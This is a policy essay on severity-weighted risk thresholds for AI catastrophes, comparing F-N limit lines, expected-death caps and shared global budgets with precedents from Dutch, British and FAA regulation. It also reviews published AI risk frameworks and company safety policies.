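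A slope of 1 avoids these weights, but extending the British line still carries over a constant meant for a single site, so the whole world would get the same allowance as the neighbourhood of one plant. The line permits 0.20 deaths a year, which, spread over eight billion people, is a yearly risk of 2.5 in 100 billion for each person. That is 40,000 times stricter than the 1 in a million that the Health and Safety Executive suggested might be broadly acceptable for an individual. A regulator may have good reasons to be that strict about a technology that could kill millions at once, but would have to defend the constant separately from the slope.

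The slope can change as deaths rise. A regulator could use a slope of 1 up to a million deaths and 1.5 beyond that, on the grounds that societies can recover from most disasters below that size. The limit for a million deaths would stay at 1 in 100 million a year, but the limit for 8 billion would fall from 1.25 in a trillion to about 1.4 in 100 trillion, which is 89 times stricter. The regulator would have to judge at what death toll recovery starts to fail, and accidents that kill 50 people provide almost no evidence about that.

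## Should there be a limit for each level of severity, a weighted total, or both?

An activity satisfies a limit line only if its F-N curve stays on or below the line at every death toll.

A regulator could instead add up the harm from all the possible accidents and cap the total. To do this, the regulator multiplies each outcome's yearly probability p by a weight w that depends on its death toll d, and requires the sum to stay within a budget B:

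p₁w(d₁) + p₂w(d₂) + … + pₙw(dₙ) ≤ B

If every death counts the same, w(d) is d, and the weighted total is expected deaths. A regulator who thinks large accidents deserve extra weight can make w rise faster than d. Under a combined rule, an activity has to meet both the limit for each level of severity and the limit on the weighted total.

The Dutch government has used both approaches for different dangers. It judged chemical plants against a line that gave large accidents extra weight, but counted every death equally when it compared the costs and benefits of flood defences (Jongejan, 2008, *How safe is safe enough?*).

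A line of F = 0.01 / N and a cap of 0.01 expected deaths a year always give the same result for an activity with only one possible accident, but their results can differ when several accidents are possible, as they would be with any real AI system.

### The case against limit lines

Evans and Verlander argued in *What Is Wrong with Criterion FN‐Lines for Judging the Tolerability of Risk?* (1997) that limit lines can lead to unreasonable and inconsistent decisions. Evans and Høj set out the reasoning in *FN-criterion lines, criticism by Evans and Verlander* (2023). Comparing an activity's curve with a limit line means dividing the curve's frequency by the permitted frequency at every death toll. The activity passes if the largest of these ratios is at most 1, so the result depends only on one extreme feature of the risk. Decision theorists call this a minimax rule, because it prefers the option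 whose worst feature is least bad.

If the limit line is F = 0.01 / N, a system that has a 1.1 in 10,000 yearly chance of killing 100 people fails, because the limit for 100 deaths is 1 in 10,000. It causes 0.011 expected deaths a year. Another system could have accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths and lie exactly on the line at each size. It passes, although Høj calculates that it causes about 0.075 expected deaths a year, nearly seven times as many as the system that fails.

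Engineers could even get the failing system approved by making it more dangerous. Suppose they make a change that cuts the chance of killing 100 people to 0.9 in 10,000 but adds a 9 in 10,000 chance of killing 10. The new curve is just under the line at both death tolls, but expected deaths rise from 0.011 to 0.018 a year.

The gap can be wider for AI because the possible death tolls cover a wider range. A system that lay on the same line from one death to eight billion would have about 23 times as many expected deaths as a system with only one possible accident, at the limit.

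Evans and Verlander considered inconsistency the more serious problem. They argued that if two plants are each exactly at their limit, the pair should be exactly at their combined limit. Limit lines don't guarantee this. Evans and Høj give an example in which the line for each plant is F = 1 / N. One plant kills 10 people once in ten years and the other kills 100 people once in 100 years, so both are exactly on the line. The line for the pair is F = 2 / N, which allows 0.2 events a year with 10 or more deaths. The pair has 0.11 such events a year, 55% of what the line allows.

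This means two plants that each fail on their own can pass when assessed together. If both accidents happened 50% more often, each plant would exceed its own limit by half. The pair would still pass, with 0.165 events a year that kill 10 or more people (the limit is 0.2) and 0.015 that kill 100 or more (the limit is 0.02). An owner could get both plants approved by applying for a joint licence, without making either safer.

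Choosing between designs at random can have the same effect. Suppose the limit is the line F = 0.01 / N and a developer has two possible designs, one with a 1.5 in 1,000 yearly chance of killing 10 people and the other with a 1.5 in 100,000 chance of killing 1,000. Each exceeds its limit by 50%. But if the developer tosses a coin to choose between them, the chance of killing 10 or more people is about 0.76 in 1,000 and the chance of killing 1,000 is 0.75 in 100,000. Both are within the limits, so the regulator would approve the coin toss but reject whichever design it selected.

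Regulators are unlikely to license AI systems by coin toss, but a developer may be unsure which of two flaws its system has. If it thinks the two flaws above are equally likely, the system passes, but if it investigates, the system will fail whichever flaw it finds. The rule therefore rewards the developer for not finding out how its system could go wrong, which makes it a bad rule for a technology that people still poorly understand.

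Evans and Verlander proposed minimising "expected disutility" instead. Disutility is a number for how bad an outcome is, so expected disutility is a weighted total. It avoids the problem with the coin toss because the total for the gamble is halfway between the totals for the two designs, so if both designs exceed the cap, the gamble does too. The total for two plants is the sum of their separate totals, provided that one accident can't involve both. But minimising expected disutility only ranks the options. To decide when even the best option is too dangerous, a regulator still needs a cap, or a way to weigh the harm against the benefits.

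### Trading routine deaths for a catastrophe

A weighted total treats different kinds of harm as interchangeable. For example, an AI system that helps run hospitals might cause 0.9 expected deaths a year, all in accidents that kill one patient at a time, under a regulator's cap of one expected death a year. A new version could reduce these routine deaths to 0.1 a year but add an 8 in 10 million yearly chance of an accident that kills a million people. That risk adds 0.8 expected deaths a year, so the total is still 0.9 and the system still passes.

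Someone who cares only about expected deaths has no objection to this, but anyone who is averse to catastrophe should object strongly. The regulator could make the trade harder by giving larger accidents more weight. If each accident's death toll were raised to the power of 1.2, for example, the new version would total about 12.8 and fail. But the developer could still make a smaller trade, adding a chance of about 1 in 20 million of killing a million people in exchange for the 0.8 routine deaths it prevented.

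The trade is worrying even if every death counts the same, because it replaces deaths that people can count with a risk they have to estimate. Over ten years, inspectors could check that routine deaths had fallen from about nine to about one, but they could not check the developer's estimate of the large accident's probability by counting. If the true probability were ten times the estimate, the new version would cause 8.1 expected deaths a year, nine times as many as the old one.

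A cap on expected deaths partly limits the risk of catastrophe. If the cap is B expected deaths a year, the annual probability F(N) of an event that kills N or more people can't exceed B / N, because such events contribute at least N × F(N) to expected deaths. With a cap of one expected death a year, the annual probability of an event that kills a million or more people can't exceed 1 in a million. But the cap has to be high enough to allow the routine deaths society tolerates, and a developer that eliminates those deaths can use the whole allowance for catastrophic risk.

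### What the combined rule prevents

A regulator could stop this trade by keeping the cap of one expected death a year and adding a limit line of F = 0.01 / N for accidents that kill 50 or more people. The original hospital system meets both limits. The new version meets the cap but exceeds the line, because its probability of killing a million people is 80 times the permitted 1 in 100 million a year. Preventing more routine deaths would not raise the developer's limit for a catastrophe.

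The line has to start well above one death, leaving routine deaths to be limited by the cap. If the line covered every death toll, it would allow accidents that kill one or more people only once in 100 years, and the original system would fail because its routine deaths happen more often than that.

The cap also prevents a system from using its full allowance at every death toll. The following results use the earlier line of F = 0.01 / N for accidents of every size up to 1,000 deaths, with an added cap of 0.03 expected deaths a year.

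| System | Expected deaths a year | Limit line | Cap of 0.03 | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 in 10,000 chance of killing 100 | 0.011 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| On the line at every death toll up to 1,000 | 0.075 | Passes | Fails | Fails |
| 1.5 in 1,000 chance of killing 10 | 0.015 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| 1.5 in 100,000 chance of killing 1,000 | 0.015 | Fails | Passes | Fails |
| Coin toss between the previous two | 0.015 | Passes | Passes | Passes |

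The regulator has to choose the two numbers together, because both parts matter here only when the cap is between 0.01 and 0.075. If the cap were 0.01 or lower, any system that met it would also be on or below the line, so the line would add nothing. If the cap were above 0.075, any system that met the line would also meet the cap.

The combined rule reduces the first of Evans and Verlander's problems but doesn't remove it. A system with 0.011 expected deaths can still fail while one with 0.03 passes, but the most dangerous system that can pass now has 0.03 expected deaths instead of 0.075. The coin toss still works, as it does under any rule with several separate tests, because two options can fail different tests while their average passes them all. The only way to completely prevent this is to use a single total, which would allow the hospital developer's trade again.

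Dutch flood planners have combined limits in a similar way. TU Delft describes an approach that calculates three acceptable flood probabilities, based on individual risk, societal risk and economic costs, and uses the strictest. In its worked example, the limit on individual risk allows a flood once in 10,000 years, however many people live in the area. The limit on societal risk allows a yearly flood probability of 0.11 / N², where N is the number of deaths. This limit becomes stricter than the first once a flood could kill more than about 33 people, and for 1,000 deaths it allows a flood only once in about nine million years. The Dutch government applied the principles of this approach when it developed the flood standards in force since 2017.

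Defenders of limit lines can reply that a line is meant to prompt questions, not to rank options. The Dutch line for chemical plants works this way, so a plant that is 10% over gets more scrutiny but isn't automatically refused. Evans and Verlander's examples are much less damaging to a line used like this. But the reply is weaker for a limit meant to stop a company from releasing a dangerous AI system, because a small difference in risk then decides whether the company can release it.

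They can also say that a line keeps one very uncertain estimate from hiding the other dangers. If analysts can't tell whether the yearly chance of killing all eight billion people is 1 in a billion or 1 in a trillion, that outcome contributes either 8 expected deaths a year or 0.008. In a total, this uncertainty outweighs every other danger. With a line, the system may still exceed the limit at eight billion deaths, but the regulator can see whether it also exceeds the limit at 1,000 and require the company to fix that.

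Combining a weighted total with limits for each level of severity seems best for AI, with those limits applied only to large accidents. A regulator could avoid rewarding ignorance by requiring a developer that is unsure which flaw its system has to pass the test separately for each serious possibility. Some systems that would pass on average would then fail, but companies would no longer gain by not finding out which flaw their system has.

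### Evading a limit by splitting the activity

A company can evade any of these rules if it can divide one dangerous activity into several that each get a full allowance. Under a line of F = 0.01 / N, a model with a 4 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people exceeds its limit fourfold. The company could sell it as four specialised models, for chemistry, medicine, programming and engineering, each with a quarter of the risk. All four would pass, but the public would be in as much danger as before. The four models would also meet a cap of 0.01 expected deaths per model.

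Dividing a chemical plant can make people safer, since two small tanks far apart are unlikely to explode together. But four versions of an AI model may share the same flaw, so treating them as separate systems on paper may not reduce the risk of an accident.

The FAA, which regulates American rocket launches, replaced separate limits of 30 in a million each for debris, toxic release and blast with a single limit of 1 in 10,000 (*Changing the Collective Risk Limits for Launches and Reentries*, 2016). These figures are expected casualties per launch, so the old and new limits are all weighted totals in which every casualty counts the same. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one casualty is therefore exactly at the new limit, and so is a 1 in a million chance of 100 casualties.

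The total allowance barely changed, but a single hazard can now account for all of it. The limit for a launch whose risk came entirely from debris was 30 in a million and is now more than three times that. The old debris limit had caused difficulties in practice. The FAA's *Waiver of Acceptable Risk Restriction for Launch* (2016) concerns SpaceX's request to waive it for a launch.

The FAA also rounds estimates to one significant figure, so a launch with an estimate of 149 in a million still meets the limit. ACTA, a company that commented on the proposal, objected that this made the limit 50% looser than the one the Air Force and NASA used. The FAA replied that the difference was meaningless because the estimates were too uncertain. For the Delta II rocket, which had failed in 9 of 227 launches, valid methods gave failure probabilities from less than 2% to more than 4%. That is a fair point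 about any one launch, but the rounding would still allow more total risk over hundreds of launches.

The main advantage of merging hazards under one limit is that companies can reduce whichever hazard is cheapest to reduce. Koessler and colleagues similarly argue that, for AI, measuring different dangers in the same unit helps companies allocate safety resources consistently. But separate limits for biological attacks, cyberattacks and loss of control would prevent a company from offsetting a higher chance of a pandemic with better protection against hackers. Merging makes sense if the possible harms are similar in size, as they roughly are for debris and blast. If one hazard could kill a thousand times as many people as the others, the regulator should keep a separate limit for it or add a limit for that level of severity.

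The FAA also had to decide which activities to count together. It gave launch and reentry separate limits of 1 in 10,000 each, even when the same vehicle does both, because they are separate events and a launch may fail before there is any reentry to assess. For suborbital flights, which go up and come straight back down, it kept a single limit. Sierra Nevada, a space company, wanted two, but its competitor XCOR pointed out that a suborbital vehicle is certain to come down, typically about four minutes later. The FAA agreed that nothing happens in between to justify a second limit.

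A similar test might work for AI. If a developer publishes a model that anyone can download and modify, people will almost certainly modify it, so it would be reasonable to count the risk from modified versions against the original release. Training a new model later would be a separate decision and could have its own allowance.

Dividing an activity can also leave gaps between the parts. ACTA noted that neither the launch budget nor the reentry budget would include the risk of a spacecraft breaking down in orbit and eventually falling to Earth uncontrolled. The FAA agreed, but said the law let it license only deliberate reentries. A limit that covered only the release of AI models would have a similar gap, because someone could steal a model that its developer never released.

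The rocket rules also limit the risk to any individual, generally to 1 in a million. This prevents a launch company from concentrating the danger on a few people under the flight path, which a single total would allow. *FAA Protection Criteria for FSSystems and Abort IAC Washington* describes a later proposal to use "conditional expected casualties", the average number of casualties if a failure happens, to decide whether a rocket needs a system that can end a dangerous flight. A very reliable rocket could easily meet the limit on expected casualties and still need such a system because a failure would hurt many people. The limit on collective risk is still a single total for the three hazards, according to *Safety criteria* in eCFR, the online edition of American federal regulations.

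Like a limit per nuclear plant, a limit per launch doesn't cap the total risk. The FAA said in 2016 that it would periodically review the limit, taking the number of launches into account. TU Delft gives the example of a car that has a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of killing someone through a technical fault. A thousand of these cars in the Netherlands would cause one death per century on average, while ten million would cause 100 deaths a year.

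### Sharing a global budget

To cap the total risk from AI, governments would have to set an overall limit and then divide it among developers. For example, they might agree that all AI systems together may have no more than a 1 in 1 million chance per year of causing an event that kills a million or more people. If ten developers split that equally, each would have a limit of 1 in 10 million per year.

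Equal shares are simple, but a developer could get more of the budget by splitting up. If one of the ten developers reorganised itself as five companies, there would be 14 companies, and its owners would control 36% of the budget instead of 10%. The regulator could prevent this by treating companies under common ownership as one. New developers are a harder problem, because each one would shrink everybody else's share, and an existing model that was within its limit in January might exceed it in June. Governments could hold back part of the budget for newcomers, but everyone else would face stricter limits in the meantime.

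The same arithmetic applies to the Dutch advisory committee's formula for dividing a national limit among plants, so if the number of plants doubles, each plant's limit becomes twice as strict. The formula also assumes that accidents at different plants are independent, but two AI models with the same flaw could fail together. They could kill 2,000 people in one event, although neither developer's own F-N curve would show an accident with more than 1,000 deaths. Expected deaths can be added across companies even when failures are linked, which is a practical advantage of using them for the shared part of a budget. Enforcing an F-N line across the whole industry would require studying how the failures are connected.

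Governments could also divide the budget in proportion to revenue or use. Companies could not then gain by splitting up, but a company would be allowed to pose more risk as it grew, and small developers might get shares too small to release anything.

Jongejan offers a reason not to use any uniform rule. He argues that limits on societal risk are about efficiency, not fairness, and should differ when the cost of reducing risk is unusually high or low. Imagine two developers that each have a 3 in 10 million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe and must reduce their combined risk to 4 in 10 million. Each reduction of 1 in 10 million would cost the first developer $10 million and the second $100 million. If each developer makes one such reduction, the total cost is $110 million. If the first developer makes both, the public gets the same protection for $20 million.

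Developers could reach that result themselves if governments let them buy and sell shares of the budget. The second company would pay the first to make the extra reduction. But a company that underestimated its risk would need fewer shares and could sell the rest, so trading would make false estimates more profitable. A rich company could also buy most of the budget to keep competitors out of the market. Jongejan's argument depends on the assumption that only outcomes matter, and people who think every company owes the public the same care would reject it regardless of the savings.

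Even with agreed shares, governments would have to decide whose share each risk counts against. Suppose ten companies sell models that are equally useful to a terrorist group, and the group needs only one. If any one company withdrew its model, the group would use another, so each company could truthfully say its model adds nothing to the risk, and the attack would count against no company's share. Koessler and colleagues warn of a similar problem when companies include competitors' expected releases in the baseline, since each may then act recklessly because it expects the others to. A global budget would have to count the whole risk against the ten companies together, perhaps a tenth each, even though none of them could reduce it alone.

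## What has been proposed and adopted for AI?

Researchers have proposed several rules that set the permitted probability of an AI catastrophe according to its severity, but companies have adopted almost no rules of this kind. SaferAI, an organisation that rates AI companies' risk management, assessed twelve company policies in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* and found that none defined the company's risk tolerance as a combination of probability and severity.

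### Limits borrowed from older industries

The most specific proposal came from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a research group. Its paper *Responsible Scaling* (Anderson-Samways, Ee and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's first safety policy with British government guidance. Anthropic had defined "AI Safety Levels", based on the biosafety levels of laboratories that handle dangerous germs. A model that reaches a higher level needs tighter security and stronger protection against misuse. But Anthropic described the levels vaguely. Level 3, for example, began at a "significant increase" in the risk of catastrophic misuse, and experts could easily disagree about whether a model had reached it.

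Anderson-Samways and colleagues suggested starting each level at a yearly probability of an event that kills 1,000 or more people. They took their figures from a 2016 survey of other industries, in which the highest tolerable frequency for such events ranged from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 10 billion per year. A company would pick a figure in that range for level 4 and one a hundred times lower for level 3. The figures would fall in proportion as the death toll rose, giving a limit line with a slope of 1.

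| Deaths | Level 3, most lenient | Level 4, most lenient | Level 3, strictest | Level 4, strictest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 or more | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 1 trillion | 1 in 10 billion |
| 1 million or more | 1 in 1 billion | 1 in 10 million | 1 in 1 quadrillion | 1 in 10 trillion |

These figures refer to the risk before the company adds any safeguards, so they determine which safeguards the model needs, not how much risk the public may finally bear. Under the lenient figures, an unprotected model with a 1 in 50,000 yearly chance of killing 1,000 people is at level 3, and the company may release it with level 3 safeguards. Anderson-Samways and colleagues also want companies to keep adding safeguards until the risk falls below a target set in advance. This second step is essential because a model could reach level 4, receive every safeguard on the list and still be too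 dangerous.

The main weakness is that the strictest figure is a million times lower than the most lenient, and a company choosing for itself will probably pick a lenient one. Neither figure was meant for anything like an AI model. The Health and Safety Executive set the most lenient figure in 1991 and later made it ten times stricter, although the International Maritime Organization still uses the original for some purposes. The strictest figure is a Czech rule for hazardous facilities and may be unrealistic for many of them. Anderson-Samways and colleagues called their numbers tentative and wanted a government or industry body to set standard ones.

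They also recommended separate thresholds for different dangers, such as biological and cyber misuse. This makes sense because the safeguards differ, but to keep the total risk the same, each threshold would have to be stricter than a single one covering all dangers.

### Probability times severity

In *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, Campos, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) propose that a developer's risk tolerance should eventually be the product of probability and severity over a period of time. Their fictional example is a less than 1% chance per year of $500 million in economic damage.

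The example and the definition are two different rules. The 1% rule sets a fixed limit on the yearly probability of a loss above $500 million. Multiplying 1% by $500 million gives a limit on expected loss of $5 million a year. Suppose a system has a 0.1% yearly chance of causing a $100 billion loss and no other possible accident. It meets the 1% rule, but its expected loss is $100 million a year, twenty times the $5 million limit. Only the expected-loss limit accounts for how far a loss exceeds $500 million. It is the stricter rule, because any system that meets it also meets the 1% rule.

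Until better estimates exist, Campos and colleagues would let developers describe the harm in words and put a number only on its probability. They illustrate this with a limit of 10% a year on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure. At 10% a year, the chance of at least one such attack in ten years would be 65%. Like other fixed targets, this limit would count an hour without power in one town the same as a month without power across a country. A developer could fix this by setting separate limits for several scenarios, such as a 1 in 100 yearly chance of a brief local blackout and a 1 in 100,000 yearly chance of a national one that lasts weeks.

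Campos and colleagues compare the tolerance to a budget that a developer divides among its model's abilities. A developer that wants to improve its model's programming could allot more of the budget to the risk of cyberattacks and less to other dangers. They describe the tolerance as the total risk that society accepts from AI systems and think regulators should set it. In the meantime, they would have each developer set its own tolerance, which would leave the total risk uncapped.

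In 2025 the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative brought together experts from government, companies, universities and campaign groups to discuss a standard set of risk tiers. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) reports the results. The tiers would classify AI systems by expected harm and assign safeguards to each tier in advance. Where nobody can estimate expected harm, companies would use representative scenarios instead. Where scenarios also fail, they would use levels of model ability. Several participants, including Campos and Schuett, also worked on the other proposals, so the agreement between the proposals is not independent support.

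In the memo's example, an 85% chance of a relatively insignificant harm and a 1% chance of a serious one might both be acceptable, while chances of 95% and 5% might both be unacceptable. The cut-off is therefore between 85% and 95% for insignificant harm and between 1% and 5% for serious harm. If both cut-offs represent the same expected harm, a serious harm is between 17 and 95 times as bad as an insignificant one. A ratio that small could not cover AI accidents that range from one death to a million. The percentages are illustrative, but anyone who sets such cut-offs is also choosing how much worse a large harm is than a small one, and should check what that ratio is.

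The memo also recommends safety buffers, so that a system close to the top of one tier is treated as belonging to the next. The buffer should be larger where measurements are less certain and in the higher tiers. Larger buffers in the higher tiers make the limit steeper. Suppose a regulator starts from a line with a slope of 1 but, to allow for error, halves the permitted frequency at 1,000 deaths and divides it by ten at a million. The slope between those two points becomes about 1.23. This extra strictness is justified by possible error in the estimates rather than by catastrophe aversion, so much of the reason for it would disappear if analysts learned to estimate large accidents as well as small ones.

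Yao (2025), in *The Alignment Trap*, applies the formula of the limit line directly to AI:

F × N^α ≤ k

Here α is at least 1, and k is the constant written as C in earlier formulas. Yao assumes that the damage a system could do rises with its capability, so the permitted probability of catastrophe falls as systems become more capable. As capability grows without limit, the permitted rate of unsafe behaviour approaches zero, and Yao argues that nobody could verify that a powerful system meets such a standard.

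The first part of this is a fair description of how a severity-weighted limit affects more capable systems. But the permitted probability reaches zero only if the possible damage is infinite. If damage is measured in deaths among people now alive, it can't exceed about eight billion, and the permitted probability at that level is tiny but not zero.

Yao also argues that powerful systems need an error rate below one in a billion, because even one in a billion would be too high. At that rate, a system that makes 1,000 decisions a second would fail catastrophically every 11.6 days. This calculation treats every error as a catastrophe. If only one error in a billion led to a catastrophe, the same system would cause one about every 30 million years. Yao's broader claim, that machine learning cannot logically be made safe, is far more contentious than the formula, which doesn't depend on it. But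 the formula can't serve as a limit until someone chooses k and α.

### From a risk threshold to a capability threshold

Koessler and colleagues would use a risk threshold mainly behind the scenes. They think estimates of AI risk are too unreliable to decide on their own whether a company may release a model. Companies should instead use a risk threshold to work out which abilities are too dangerous without extra safeguards, and then test their models for those abilities. The method has three steps:

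1. Decide how much risk is acceptable.
2. Build a risk model, which traces the ways in which a model's abilities could lead to harm.
3. Find the level of ability at which the risk would exceed the threshold, and the safeguards that would bring it back down.

Biological weapons can illustrate the method. Koessler and colleagues mention five stages of an attack: ideation, acquisition, magnification, formulation and release. They suggest asking different experts about each stage, so that no single expert can easily produce the total the company wants. The numbers below are invented.

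Suppose that, under the risk threshold, a model may add no more than 1 in 10,000 to the yearly probability of an attack that kills 1,000 people. One group attempts such an attack each year. It has a 50% chance of getting through the first stage and a 20% chance of getting through the last, with or without a model. The model can help with the three stages in between.

| What the model can do | Success at acquisition | Success at magnification | Success at formulation | Yearly probability of an attack | Added by the model |
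|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 10% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 | None |
| Summarise published research | 11% | 10% | 10% | 1.1 in 10,000 | 0.1 in 10,000 |
| Solve common laboratory problems | 20% | 20% | 10% | 4 in 10,000 | 3 in 10,000 |
| Guide a beginner through all three stages | 30% | 30% | 30% | 27 in 10,000 | 26 in 10,000 |

The probability of an attack is the product of the probabilities of its five stages. Without a model, for example, it is 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.2, or 1 in 10,000. A model that can only summarise research adds a tenth of the risk that the risk threshold allows. A model that can solve common laboratory problems adds three times the allowed amount, so the company should set its capability threshold no higher than that ability.

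By the same calculation, reducing the added risk from 3 in 10,000 to 1 in 10,000 requires safeguards that prevent two thirds of groups from getting the model's help. For a model that can guide a beginner, safeguards must stop just over 96% of groups.

Severity matters at the first step. If the attack would kill a million people instead of 1,000, a limit line with a slope of 1 would reduce the allowance to 1 in 10 million a year. Even the model that only summarises research would then exceed the allowance a hundredfold, so its safeguards would have to stop 99% of groups. A company can therefore use a severity-weighted limit to set the capability threshold, without comparing a risk estimate with the limit at every release.

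Once the company has set the threshold, it only has to test what its model can do, but the threshold depends on assumptions, some of them about the world outside the company. If five groups a year tried to carry out an attack instead of one, safeguards on the model that solves laboratory problems would have to stop about 93% of groups instead of 67%, even though the model had not changed. Few companies seem prepared to notice when outside risks change. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave ten of the twelve companies 10% or less for monitoring such changes, including changes in what attackers can do. The other two, Google DeepMind and Meta, got 50% and 25%. Caputo and colleagues suggest that governments supply this kind of information, since they can survey hostile groups better than AI companies can.

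Campos and colleagues describe a similar method but tie each level of risk to a required level of protection. In their fictional example, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a test of cybersecurity skills, must have a specified level of protection against theft. If the company can't reach that level, it must stop development until it can. They point out that fixing any two of the risk tolerance, the model's ability and the strength of the safeguards determines the third. In the biological example, a limit of 1 in 10,000 and the ability to solve laboratory problems mean that safeguards must stop two thirds of groups.

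Koessler and colleagues would leave companies more discretion. They want risk thresholds to inform decisions but not determine them, at least until estimates improve. A company might keep a capability threshold that seems too lax if it has good reason to think the risk estimate is unreliable. This is sensible when an estimate could be wrong by a factor of a hundred, but it also lets a company dismiss any estimate it dislikes. Another of their suggestions would limit that danger by requiring the company to notify its board or a regulator if the estimate exceeded the risk threshold. A company that disputed the estimate would then have to convince the board or regulator, which could have the power to veto the release.

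### What companies have written down

By the time of SaferAI's assessment, twelve companies had published safety policies of the kind they promised at the Seoul summit. The policies give much more detail on which harms the companies want to prevent than on how likely those harms are allowed to be.

| Company | How it describes the harm | Probability it accepts | Score for risk tolerance |
|---|---|---|---|
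| Meta | Scenarios, such as widespread economic damage from large-scale fraud | Not stated | 22% |
| OpenAI | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage | Not stated | 16% |
| xAI | More than 100 deaths or over $1 billion of damage from certain kinds of attack | Not stated | 13% |
| Google DeepMind | "Severe harm", without a definition | Not stated | Below 10% |

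OpenAI and xAI give numbers for severity but not for probability, and Google DeepMind gives neither. xAI's figures imply a rate of $10 million per casualty, half the rate in California's law. The figures cover only weapons of mass destruction and terrorist cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and xAI does not set a tolerance for losing control of a system. Google DeepMind leaves out misaligned systems, those that pursue goals their developers did not intend, because it regards its ability thresholds for them as exploratory.

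Cohere, which develops language models for businesses, rates the likelihood and severity of various harms from "low" to "very high". The chipmaker NVIDIA defines risk as likelihood times severity times observability, but SaferAI found no apparent connection between this formula and the company's risk scenarios. Neither company says what combination of likelihood and severity would be unacceptable.

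Some of the companies' capability thresholds are more precise than their risk tolerances. For example, OpenAI has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which a model reaches if it makes possible a whole generation's improvement in a fifth of the time that this took in 2024, sustained for several months. A tester could in principle check this. But the threshold doesn't show how likely OpenAI thinks such a model is to cause a disaster, or why it uses a fifth rather than a third.

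SaferAI scored the companies' policies on 65 criteria, each from 0% for something a policy doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary treatment. Firm commitments scored higher than phrases such as "may consider". One researcher scored the criteria on risk tolerance, and two others checked the scores for consistency across companies.

The score for risk tolerance depends on whether a company describes the harm it won't accept, at least in words, whether it combines severity with probability, whether it sought outside guidance or public input, and whether it justifies departures from the norms of other industries. Meta has the highest score, although it has never said how much risk it tolerates. It scored 75% for describing catastrophic outcomes, but only 10% for combining severity with probability, because it merely hoped to encourage work on measuring risks. Almost every company scored zero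 for seeking guidance or justifying its choice.

The scores have other limitations. SaferAI derived its criteria from Campos and colleagues' framework, which its own staff wrote, so a low score partly means that a company has not followed SaferAI's own proposal. SaferAI checks whether a policy contains each element, not whether that element is adequate, so a company might score well by announcing a far too lax tolerance. Companies may also do more or less than they publish. But the central finding does not depend on the scoring, since anyone can read a policy and see whether it contains a probability.

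SaferAI calculated what a company would score if it copied its competitors' best practice on every criterion. It would score 75% for governance, such as board oversight and audits, but only 39% for analysing and evaluating risk, which includes risk tolerance. SaferAI suggests that companies have not adopted good governance methods that already exist, whereas good methods of analysing AI risk may not exist yet. A lack of methods is a plausible excuse for not estimating the probability of a catastrophe, but a weaker one for not saying what probability would be unacceptable, because a company can choose a limit before it can measure how close it is to that limit.

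A limit restrains a company only if exceeding it has consequences. None of the twelve policies scored above 50% for a clear commitment to stop development when safeguards are inadequate. OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and xAI scored 50%, although xAI said only that it "may" temporarily shut down a system. Anthropic's score is for its May 2025 policy. A new version in February 2026 explicitly moved away from promises to pause unilaterally.

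Companies can also change a threshold as their models approach it. xAI published specific capability thresholds in a draft policy. In July 2025 it released Grok 4, whose performance on cybersecurity tests exceeded those thresholds, and in August it removed them from the final version of the policy. SaferAI's assessment does not establish why. SaferAI says that unless a company publishes its reasons for such a change, outsiders can't easily tell whether the company has learned something or weakened its commitment.

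Two jurisdictions have built company safety policies into their laws. Under the EU's AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models can show compliance by signing a Code of Practice. Signatories must give the EU's AI Office a safety policy that meets the Code's criteria for risk management. Caputo and colleagues note that a March 2025 draft of the Code explicitly called for risk tiers.

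California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a policy, and they can be fined up to $1 million each time they violate it, though it remains unclear what counts as a violation. This gives companies a reason to be vague, because a court could test a promise to keep the yearly probability of 1,000 deaths below 1 in 10,000 much more easily than a promise to keep risk at "acceptable levels". A law that enforces whatever companies write can therefore penalise the most specific policies, unless it also requires every company to state a limit.

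### Marginal risk and the moving baseline

Several companies judge their models by marginal risk, the increase in risk a model causes, rather than by total risk. This is reasonable for dangers that existed before AI, such as criminal attacks on computer networks, because a developer should not have to answer for all of those attacks. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend measuring the increase for such dangers and the total for new ones, such as a system that escapes human control. They add that the increase should be in absolute terms, since a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks means far more deaths than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks.

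Anthropic's first policy used a relative measure, tentatively placing the start of level 4 at the point where AI became the primary source of risk in a major area, such as biological weapons. Anderson-Samways and colleagues took this to mean that the risk from AI would have to equal the risk from everything else. They cite an estimate by Millett and Snyder-Beattie that, without AI, the yearly chance of a biological attack that kills more than 1,000 people is above 1%. On that reading, AI could add nearly another 1% to that yearly chance before level 4 began, a hundred times the most lenient limit they found in older industries.

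The allowance would also change for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. If cheaper biotechnology raised the other risks to 10% a year, AI could add almost 10% before it reached level 4, so the allowance would be largest when the world was already most dangerous. If governments made biological attacks harder, an unchanged model could cross the threshold. Because estimates of the baseline differ, a company could also choose the one that made its model look safest.

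A different problem arises when the baseline includes other companies' models. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that OpenAI and Anthropic both had clauses that let them judge their safeguards by what competitors do. Anthropic wrote in its May 2025 policy that it might lower its requirements if another developer released a dangerous model without equivalent safeguards, because its own model would then add little risk. Meta's test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" a disaster. A model that only matched an available rival would presumably not meet that test, however dangerous both were.

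The companies' reasoning is often correct for one company at one moment. Suppose two companies sell equally capable models, and with safeguards on both, AI adds 1 in 100,000 to the yearly probability of an attack. The first company removes its safeguards, and the added risk rises to 1 in 1,000 because terrorists can now use its model. If the second company then removes its safeguards too, the risk barely changes, because anyone they would have stopped can already use the first company's model.

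The first company can now say the same of its own model. Neither company can bring the risk back down alone, and the public faces a hundred times the original risk. The argument also assumes that the two models are perfect substitutes. In practice, a second unprotected model adds some risk if it is cheaper, better at a particular task, or still available after the authorities shut down the first.

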